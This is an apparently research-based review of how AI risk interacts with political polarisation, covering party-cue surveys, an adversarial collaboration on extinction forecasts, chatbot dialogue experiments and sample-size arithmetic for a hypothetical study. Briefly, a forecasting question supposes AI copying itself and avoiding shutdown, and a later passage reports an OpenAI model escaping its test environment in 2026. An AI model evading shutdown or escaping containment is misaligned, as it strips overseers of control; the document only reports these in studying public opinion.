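This experiment measured how a candidate's position on AI changes people's opinion of the candidate. A party-cue experiment would instead measure how learning the candidate's position changes people's own views on the issue. The results also rely on people's predictions of how they would vote, and come from an institute that campaigns to keep states free to regulate AI. The institute grouped the states by Trump's vote only after noticing that Republicans in its six chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere, so the pattern needs confirming in new data.

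The same survey showed people quotations about AI from five public figures without naming them, so it could not test the effect of the messenger. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to cultivate moral judgement, and 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man". Naming the speakers to a random half of respondents would have shown how much Democrats' agreement with Hawley depended on not knowing who he was.

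*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes a preregistered US experiment that tested whether people excuse their own party's behaviour. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans. Participants also answered questions about AI policy. Among 1,477 respondents who viewed Republicans far more favourably than Democrats, 41% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately. However, participants read about a party misusing AI, which is different from learning that the party wants to restrict it.

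The registered trial *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, led by Siyu Wang of Villanova University, tests the other route to partisanship, in which people connect AI to an identity they already have. Participants first say what they expect AI to do. A computer then assigns them to reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural one, or neither. They divide $100 among four organisations that address different consequences of AI, and say how strongly they support policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. If thinking about class leads people to fund different causes than thinking about culture does, politicians could change what the public wants from AI policy by changing which identity they appeal to.

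Wang planned to finish the trial by 1 November 2026. Even with 800 people, the most she planned to recruit, the trial can reliably detect a difference in how identity groups respond only if that difference is at least about half a standard deviation. That is more than twice the party gap in support for AI that Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018, so a null result would not rule out differences large enough to matter. The trial's registration also doesn't mention parties.

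### Whether to keep AI safety out of party politics

Many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction want to keep AI safety out of party politics. They argue mainly that a party leader's opposition could turn much of the public against safety rules within weeks, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In the United States, most major laws need votes from both parties, and a law that one party passes alone is vulnerable when the other takes power. They often cite gun control as a warning. It was mainly a question of crime prevention until activists took over the National Rifle Association's convention in 1977 and committed the group to defending the right to bear arms. Gun control later became one of the country's most bitterly partisan issues.

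The opposing argument is that politicians rarely act without pressure, which comes from open conflict. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the losing side in a dispute gains by drawing in people who would otherwise have ignored it. AI companies have money and lobbyists, so a quiet discussion among experts and officials may favour them. Battiston and colleagues found that almost two thirds of people in their control group wanted politicians to intervene, although party leaders' Facebook posts and election programmes hardly mentioned AI. They warn that this mismatch could discourage people from taking part in politics. Avoiding conflict may also produce shallow agreement, as when Idaho's legislators agreed unanimously after removing the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased.

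Several findings weaken the case that political conflict is needed. None of the speeches made people more willing to sign a petition, so speeches by politicians about AI do not automatically mobilise the public. Colorado's limits on facial recognition were among the strictest rules that Jacobson and colleagues studied, and they passed with some Republican votes. The insurance law, which passed on a party-line vote, relied on companies testing and reporting on themselves.

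The two sides also use "politics" to mean different things. A conflict between voters and AI companies can put pressure on politicians without setting Democrats against Republicans. The dispute over whether states may regulate AI seems to be such a conflict, since the Institute for Family Studies found that Republican voters in strongly Republican states opposed candidates of their own party. Campaigners who want both pressure and broad support have good reason to look for disputes that divide each party.

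Campaigners can't control what party leaders do. Trump has already opposed a slowdown in AI development, and Republicans would hear that even if campaigners stayed out of politics. If he came to oppose safety rules in general, the vaccine findings suggest that corrections from Democrats or from campaigners whom Republicans regard as liberal would achieve little, and that other Republicans would have to make the case for the rules.

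## Exchanges between people who disagree

Unlike the audience of a headline or a speech, people in an exchange can reply, so each side can find out what the other believes and which of its own arguments fail to convince. Probably the most intensive exchange on AI risk took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, paid 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI to examine their disagreement together. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* later published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

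### Two months of argument

The project followed a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. They included experts on those threats and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Critics suggested that the two groups had not engaged with each other enough, or that nobody had argued the case for concern well.

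For the new project, Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had given a forecast below 1% in the tournament and explained it well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, they looked for people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

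This way of recruiting guaranteed a large disagreement, but it also made persuasion less likely. The sceptics had kept their forecasts below 1% in a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, so the group excluded anyone those arguments had convinced.

The project lasted eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member of the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. The sceptics also read essays on the dangers of AI and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The concerned group had no equivalent reading, so the project was a more thorough test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case persuades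 concerned people.

The table shows the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but by only 8% in log odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was that policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had come out just before the project started. There was no control group of similar people who did not take part, so it is impossible to tell how much the discussions contributed.

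### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one about events before 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. From these answers, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how likely each participant should consider a catastrophe if the event did not happen. They could do this because a participant's forecasts for the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the participant thinks each outcome is, must average to the participant's current forecast.

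A crux is valuable if the answer could change the forecast a lot and if that answer is reasonably likely. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called the value of information. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe:

value = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures how far the forecast moves, from p to q:

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

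In their example, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. The forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28% if this happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the crux is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% as much information.

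Few questions did much better. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's best crux, the median value was about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. The next table shows five of the more informative questions. The last two columns show each group's median forecast of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned: if yes / if no | Sceptics: if yes / if no |
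|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technologies that could kill everyone make progress | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

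The two groups would mostly respond to different evidence. Progress in lethal technologies would worry the sceptics but would not change the median concerned participant's view. Each group would also respond strongly if people it trusts changed their minds. The forecasts imply that participants imagined alignment researchers becoming less worried and superforecasters becoming more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason for the strong response is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of surprising new evidence, but they can't rule out that participants would simply defer to those colleagues.

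Several popular topics were poor cruxes. At least half of each group would not change their forecast if they learned that AI had sped up US economic growth, that governments required testing of AI models, or that AI risk had become more politicised.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated each crux's "value of discrimination", which measures how much less two people would expect to disagree once they knew the answer. The first question in the table scored highest. It concerns tests by METR, an organisation that assesses whether AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous, or by a similar group. A typical pair of opponents would expect the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

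That figure depends heavily on the scale. Suppose the group medians were the estimates of two people, a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 0.1%. If the evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the sceptic would move to 1% and the concerned person would stay at 25%. The gap would shrink by 4% measured in percentage points, but by 40% measured in log odds. The sceptic's estimate would have risen tenfold, a large response to evidence, but the two would still be far from agreeing about what to do.

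Arithmetic also limits how much any crux can be expected to change a forecast. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later forecast 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Strong sceptics must therefore expect most future evidence to leave them sceptical.

### Why they still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the simplest one, that the groups had not understood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each group's account of the other side mostly matched what the other group had written. For example, concerned participants knew sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard and that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

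A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's published summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments left out one of them, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The omission may matter more than it first appears. Each group thought the outcome the other expected was unlikely because it depended on a long chain of conditions, so part of their dispute was over which outcome to treat as the default.

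The groups did expect different things by 2030, which is the second explanation for their disagreement. But the cruxes were weak, so most of the disagreement would remain even after both groups learned what happened by then.

The third is that the two groups expected different things in the longer term, though they agreed more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. When asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. They differed mainly on timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

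The groups agreed about the risk of a "severe outcome" over a thousand years, but they might still disagree about extinction alone, because the term also included a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. For 2100, asking about a less extreme outcome narrowed the gap only somewhat. The median forecast probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group.

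The last explanation is that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Another reader of the institute's summary objected that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory. If so, the different styles of reasoning are partly a result of the disagreement. The institute would like to know whether the same people also trust long arguments on other subjects, which would help settle the point.

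Participants in other adversarial collaborations have more often reported some change in beliefs. Of the scholars surveyed about their own experience in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Those scholars could usually test their dispute with an experiment, which is not possible for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

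### Who forecast AI progress better

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks predictions on 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

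The sceptics' underestimates of AI progress do not show that they are probably wrong about catastrophe too. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was. The AI questions are more relevant than the others, but there were few of them, and a person can underestimate the speed of progress without being wrong about its dangers.

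The cruxes suggest that many sceptics would not see underestimating AI progress as a reason to worry. Questions about AI's ability to write code and solve new mathematical problems had no value for the median sceptic. Someone who already expected very capable AI this century, but doubted that it would kill everyone, has little reason to change their forecast of extinction just because AI is improving faster than expected.

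The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 may be closer to what they had in mind. News of the escape made catastrophic risk plausible to conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. Asking the 22 participants for new forecasts would show whether sceptical forecasters respond in the same way.

### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

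A common explanation for scepticism is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" camps, seems to support this. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence (the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on) and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors).

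Many experts barely knew these ideas. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Experts who knew the ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

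The link does not show that teaching sceptics these ideas would make them worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who dismiss the whole subject have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Either tendency would produce the same pattern even if reading changed nobody's mind.

The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Much of the correlation could come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who learn the concepts as part of their job and were far less likely than others to call the risks overstated. If they were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, this alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18.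 The link among other AI researchers would then be very small.

Field's own experiment is more direct evidence. After reading one of four randomly assigned texts, experts became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no text clearly did better than another. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are harder for the theory to explain. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the arguments for concern, but their median forecast rose by just 0.02 percentage points.

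Unfamiliarity could still explain some doubt among people who have never considered the subject. To test this fairly, researchers could take a group of experts unfamiliar with the concepts, teach the concepts to a random half, check that this half had learned them, and then compare the two halves' views.

### Talking to a chatbot from the other side

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to discuss extinction risk with someone who disagrees with them. Several experiments have done something similar with other political issues, using AI chatbots as the opponent. A chatbot is always available, and researchers can control what it says.

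In real conversations, a Democrat who talks to a Republican is usually also talking to someone who disagrees, so it is hard to separate the effect of party from the effect of disagreement. Kim and colleagues separated the two in their experiment with partisan chatbots, which they ran in September 2025 and published in June 2026. Each participant chose an issue and wrote down their position. The researchers randomly assigned which party the chatbot supported and whether it agreed with the participant. Each conversation lasted up to four exchanges.

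Chatbots reduced affective polarisation in both surprising combinations, when one from the other party agreed with the participant and when one from the participant's own party disagreed. The larger reduction was 5.3 points, about a ninth of the starting level of 47.5. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed, as people expect, also seemed to lower affective polarisation, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

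The conversations changed where participants thought the parties stood even more than how they felt about them. When the other party's chatbot agreed with them, participants placed that party 11.3 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale. Kim and colleagues count this as a reduction in perceived polarisation, but participants' perceptions may not have become more accurate. The chatbot agreed with whatever the participant had written, so someone with an unusual view could have wrongly concluded that the other party shared it. Checking this would have required comparing participants' guesses with the party's real opinions.

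At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the 1,983 participants answered a second survey, and nearly all the effects had disappeared. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still felt 3.9 points further from their party, but no increase in closeness to the other party lasted.

Lira Luttges and colleagues compared people's guesses about others' opinions with the real ones in five experiments, published in July 2026, with 3,960 people. They use the term "synthetic contact" for a conversation with a chatbot that plays a typical member of the other party. In one experiment, 500 Democrats and Republicans guessed the other party's views on environmentally friendly shopping, talked to the chatbot for ten minutes, and guessed again. Their second guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. Democrats began with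 a much larger perception gap than Republicans and improved more.

The chatbots were inaccurate. The Republican chatbot was 0.61 standard deviations less favourable to green products than real Republicans, though this was still much closer to the truth than Democrats' own guesses. The Democratic chatbot was 0.56 standard deviations too favourable, more than twice Republicans' original error of 0.24, so Republicans who fully believed it would have ended up less accurate than they began. Republicans became slightly more accurate anyway, but a chatbot could easily widen a small perception gap. This experiment also had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from people thinking harder the second time.

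The evidence on warmth is stronger, because two of the other experiments randomly assigned people to a control condition. In the larger one, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes either to a Republican chatbot or to one that argued about cats and dogs. Warmth towards Republicans was 9.8 points higher after the political conversation. A week later, the difference was 1.0 point, which chance could explain. Both experiments included only Democrats, so they can't show whether Republicans would respond as strongly.

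Chatbots may be most useful for getting people to talk at all. In one experiment, participants were willing to spend an average of 9.7 minutes contemplating their own death to avoid discussing immigration with a real opponent for three minutes, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid discussing it with a chatbot. In another, 67% of people who had talked to a chatbot representing the other party chose a conversation with a real opponent over three minutes of contemplating death, compared with 61% of people who had talked about pets.

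### Debate or common ground

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, published in May, tested how such a conversation should work. They asked 527 Americans to argue about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Most talked to a chatbot, for about 16 minutes, while 58 wrote an essay instead. Chance decided two things about each conversation:

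- whether people defended their own view against a chatbot that opposed it, or played devil's advocate against a chatbot that shared it;
- whether the chatbot tried to win a debate or looked for common ground.

A random half could also earn a small bonus, which had no effect on how they felt about the other side.

In conversations with a chatbot, defending one's own view reduced polarisation more than playing devil's advocate did, although classroom experiments had suggested that playing devil's advocate opens people's minds. It reduced the difference in how people judged those who agreed and disagreed with them on the issue by 0.21 standard deviations more, and moved their own opinions further towards the other side by a similar margin. It also moved opinions 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than writing an essay for one's own view did. Defending one's own view probably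 worked better than playing devil's advocate because people heard the opposing case from a well-informed partner, whereas the devil's advocates heard eloquent arguments for what they already believed. About 17% of the devil's advocates never argued against their own view.

Debating and searching for common ground worked equally well for people defending their own view. Among people playing devil's advocate, searching for common ground improved feelings towards the other side by 0.26 standard deviations more than debating did. A competitive format is therefore not necessarily harmful, at least when the opponent is a polite AI. People may find it harder to lose an argument to another person. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a study of conversations between Democrats and Republicans in which describing a perfect day made people less hostile, but debating their disagreements did not.

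Two weeks later, 350 people returned for another conversation on a new topic. The improvement in feelings had disappeared among those who had defended their own view. Devil's advocates scored slightly higher than before on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's point of view, so the harder task may have a delayed benefit. But Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and only ten people in the essay group were available for comparison.

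Two features of this experiment would suit a study of AI risk. It measured feelings towards people on the other side of the issue, regardless of party, and it presented each person with the case against their own view. If these arguments persuaded both people who worry about AI and people who doubt the risk, the gap between them would narrow. But a chatbot is less suitable when the topic is AI, because people who distrust AI may dismiss what it tells them, and a polite, helpful chatbot might make the technology seem safer whichever side it argues.

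### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Researchers can also bring members of the public together. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public takes a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then retakes the survey. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer participants and lasts longer, and it ends with recommendations.

Deliberative polls on AI have covered narrower topics than extinction. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The lab compared them with control groups, so the effect of deliberation can be separated from that of the month's news. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* lists an earlier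 poll, run with Meta, that surveyed 1,545 people in four countries before and after they discussed AI chatbots.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* combines a citizens' assembly held in Switzerland in November 2025 with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Survey respondents were mainly concerned about malicious uses of AI (81%) and deepfakes (77%). According to the EPFL AI Center, the assembly's 40 members agreed on 20 proposals in four days. Agreed proposals are useful to a government, but they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. People may support the same proposal for opposite reasons, as Jacobson and colleagues warned about state legislators.

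No assembly or deliberative poll seems to have measured the public's views on extinction risk before and after discussion. The nearest equivalent is the Harvard book talk, where Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people who had chosen to attend. A deliberative poll would also recruit doubters, and could measure whether their views and those of the worried participants converged.

### Beliefs, feelings and understanding

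The formats changed different things, and a format that succeeds at one may do nothing for another.

| Format | Own opinion | Feelings towards opponents | Beliefs about opponents | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Little change | Not measured before and after | Each side could summarise most of the other's arguments | No follow-up |
| Other party's chatbot agrees (Kim and colleagues) | No clear change | 4.3 points warmer | Other party seemed 11.3 points closer | Gone after four weeks or more |
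| Chatbot plays a typical opponent (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | Not tested | 9.8 points warmer | More accurate by 0.39 points out of 5 | Warmth mostly gone after a week |
| Defending one's own view against a chatbot (Zhu and colleagues) | Moved towards the other side | 0.27 to 0.34 standard deviations less polarised | Not tested | Better feelings gone after two weeks |

Only the last format clearly changed people's own opinions. In an earlier experiment, cited in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a chatbot also changed opinions by giving believers in conspiracy theories evidence tailored to what each of them believed. Their belief fell substantially, and the change lasted. In both cases people heard specific arguments against their own position. Zhu and colleagues estimate that only 15% of the extra improvement in feelings came from changes of opinion, so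 the effects on feelings and opinions are largely separate.

The adversarial collaboration also gave people specific arguments, and far more of them, but their opinions hardly changed. The participants had already thought about the question for much longer than most people think about postal voting, and the sceptics had heard many of the arguments before. A chatbot can check a conspiracy theory's claims about past events against records, but a forecast for 2100 depends on judgements that no existing evidence can settle. Members of the public who have barely considered extinction risk might be easier to persuade, in either direction, than the 22 participants.

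Clarifying a dispute is useful even when nobody changes their mind. The cruxes suggest that tests showing dangerous abilities would persuade sceptical forecasters more than faster economic growth or better coding models, which a campaigner might have cited before the project. They also suggest that the same tests would reassure some of the concerned group if they repeatedly found no such abilities.

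## Designing a study that can detect or reduce polarisation

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a warning that AI could cause human extinction polarises Democrats and Republicans, and whether the effect depends on who gives the warning. No published experiment seems to have tested this, so the study below is hypothetical.

### Choosing an aim

Researchers first have to decide what counts as success. They could try to persuade people, narrow a gap between groups, reduce hostility or make beliefs more accurate, and a message that does one of these may fail at the others. For example, a warning that raises support for safety tests by 10 points in both parties persuades people but leaves the partisan gap unchanged.

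The gap between groups can also narrow because both come to believe something false. Suppose an AI model has failed 2 of 10 safety tests, and worried people guess that it failed 6 while sceptics guess 1. Everyone then believes a false news story that it failed 9. The gap of 5 disappears, but both groups are further from the truth. The team can check the accuracy of people's beliefs about things with known answers, such as test results or the opinions of the other party's supporters, but not their estimates of the probability of extinction, which nobody knows.

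Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tested 25 short videos, articles and tasks on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. Treatments that did more to reduce hostility towards the other party did not tend to do more to reduce support for political violence. The correlation between the two effects was −0.02, whereas academics and practitioners who work on polarisation had predicted about 0.5. One video, about countries where democracy had collapsed, included scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It reduced support for undemocratic practices but raised support for violence against the other party by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

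Researchers disagree about whether correcting people's beliefs about the other side makes them less hostile. In the same trial, a video that corrected exaggerated beliefs about the other party's extremism was among the more effective treatments for hostility. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024) describes research by Sean Westwood and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion. They also found that perceptions of the other party's support for violence and undemocratic practices vary greatly over time. The team should therefore measure accuracy and hostility separately, and compare people interviewed at the same time.

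The team decides that its main aim is to test whether the extinction warning widens or narrows the gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for mandatory safety tests of AI models.

### Groups, messages and measures

Two weeks before the experiment, the team asks a large panel which party they support or lean towards, how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and how strongly they support mandatory safety tests. People who put the chance of extinction below 5% count as sceptical and everyone else as worried. The cut-off is arbitrary, so the team fixes it before seeing any results. The team also keeps people with middling views, because leaving them out would make the public look more divided than it is.

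The team then invites 1,200 people from each of four groups: worried Democrats, sceptical Democrats, worried Republicans and sceptical Republicans. Equal numbers help because the precision of a gap effect depends mostly on the smallest group. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the variance of the estimated gap effect as:

variance = σ₁₁²/n₁₁ + σ₁₀²/n₁₀ + σ₀₁²/n₀₁ + σ₀₀²/n₀₀

Each term is the variance of the answers for one combination of group and message, such as sceptics who read the warning, divided by the number of people in that combination. If sceptics made up 20% of the sample instead of half, the team would need 56% more people to measure the gap effect between sceptics and worried people as precisely. However, equal groups don't match the country's population, so the team has to weight the answers before estimating national figures, which loses some precision.

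Researchers can't randomly assign people to a party, so if the warning moves Democrats more than Republicans, the reason could be party loyalty, age, education or trust in scientists. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2017) sets out the conditions under which researchers can conclude that changing a characteristic would change a treatment's effect. If the study doesn't meet those conditions, the team can still say that the warning widened the party gap, but not that partisanship was the cause.

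Within each of the four groups, the computer randomly assigns 200 people to each of six texts. This prevents one text from reaching, by chance, far more sceptical Republicans than another. Kim and colleagues used the same method in their chatbot experiment, randomising within blocks defined by party and trust in AI.

The six texts cover three subjects, each with two possible messengers. All are about 300 words long:

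- a warning that AI could cause extinction, ending with a call for mandatory safety tests;
- a warning that AI could destroy jobs, ending with the same call;
- a placebo about repairing roads, which doesn't mention AI.

The messengers are a former Democratic member of Congress and a former Republican one, who have agreed to put their names to all three texts. Pairing each subject with each messenger lets the team separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the messenger. If Republicans prefer anything signed by a Republican, that preference will also appear in their responses to the road-repair text, and the team can subtract it.

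A placebo also controls for the effect of reading something. Voelkel and colleagues had one control group that saw no message and another that read about the three branches of government. The text about government reduced hostility by itself. 23 of the 25 treatments reduced hostility significantly compared with no message, but only 16 did compared with the placebo. A placebo also lets the team apply the same reading-time rules to everyone, which the researchers in the *Science Communication* experiment could not do.

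After reading, participants answer four kinds of question:

- Belief: how likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?
- Policy: how strongly do they support mandatory safety tests, on a scale from 1 to 7?
- Warmth: how do they feel, from 0 to 100, about people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up?
- Perceived views: what percentage of the other party's supporters do they think favour mandatory tests?

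For the true answer to the last question, the team uses the responses of the other party's supporters who read the placebo, weighted to match the country. The team reports each warmth rating separately because hostility can appear to fall when people feel less warmly towards their own side, as happened in one of Kim and colleagues' conditions. The same participants answer these questions again a month later.

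### How many people the study needs

The arithmetic starts with a simpler experiment, in which N people divide equally between two texts. Each text has N/2 readers, and σ is the standard deviation of their answers. The standard error of the average effect, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is:

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To estimate a gap effect between two equal groups, the team has to compare four averages, each based on N/4 people:

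√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The gap effect therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With the usual 5% threshold, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 raises the chance of that from 50% to 80%. To detect an average effect of 0.2σ, the team needs N = (2.8 × 2 / 0.2)² = 784. For a gap effect of the same size, it needs N = (2.8 × 4 / 0.2)² = 3,136.

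| True effect | People needed for an average effect | People needed for a gap effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4σ | 196 | 784 |
| 0.2σ | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.1σ | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 0.05σ | 12,544 | 50,176 |

Gap effects are also often smaller than average effects. The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes that the gap effect (a kind of interaction) is half the size of the average effect. Because its standard error is also twice as large, the gap effect is four times as hard to distinguish from zero, and a study needs 4², or 16, times the sample size to detect it equally well. The number 16 depends on this assumption, as the next table shows. The last row extends the post's examples to a message that backfires in one group.

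| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect | Gap effect | Sample for the gap effect, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 50 | −10 | 20 | 60 | Less than half |

According to Data Colada, another blog on research methods, researchers who needed 100 people to detect a message's effect in one group need 800 to detect the difference if the effect in a second group is 70% smaller. An experiment can therefore detect strong backfire with a modest sample, but it needs thousands of people to detect the more likely result, in which a warning moves both parties in the same direction by different amounts.

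An experiment with about 1,000 participants has 80% power to detect an average effect of 0.18σ, but a change in the gap between parties has to reach 0.35σ to be detected with the same power. In 2018, the party gap in support for developing AI was about 0.2σ. If a message widened a party gap by 0.1σ, the experiment would have about a 12% chance of detecting it. A report that the message "worked equally well in both parties" may therefore mean only that the experiment was too small to find a difference.

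Small experiments that find a gap effect are likely to exaggerate it. With 1,000 people, an estimate must be at least 0.25σ to be significant. If the true gap effect is 0.1σ, every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 2.5 times the true size. In the blog post's example, where power is 10%, significant estimates average more than three times the true effect.

Siyu Wang's registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, has 600 participants in three conditions, so each comparison involves about 400 people. The formula gives 2.8 × 4σ/√400 = 0.56σ as the smallest gap effect the trial can reliably detect, which matches the figure in the registration.

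The invented study has 4,800 participants, 1,600 for each message subject. Comparing the extinction warning with the placebo uses 3,200 of them, which is enough to detect a gap effect of 0.2σ and to test whether the warning works better when it comes from the reader's own party. It isn't enough to test whether the messenger changes the gap effect. That requires comparing two gap effects, which doubles the standard error again, to 8σ/√N, so detecting a difference of 0.2σ would take 12,544 people. The team can still report an estimate of this difference with its margin of error, but shouldn't base conclusions on it.

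Asking participants about mandatory tests before the experiment could reduce the number of people needed. If r is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². In the Annenberg survey, the correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact. A correlation that high would reduce the required sample by about 41%.

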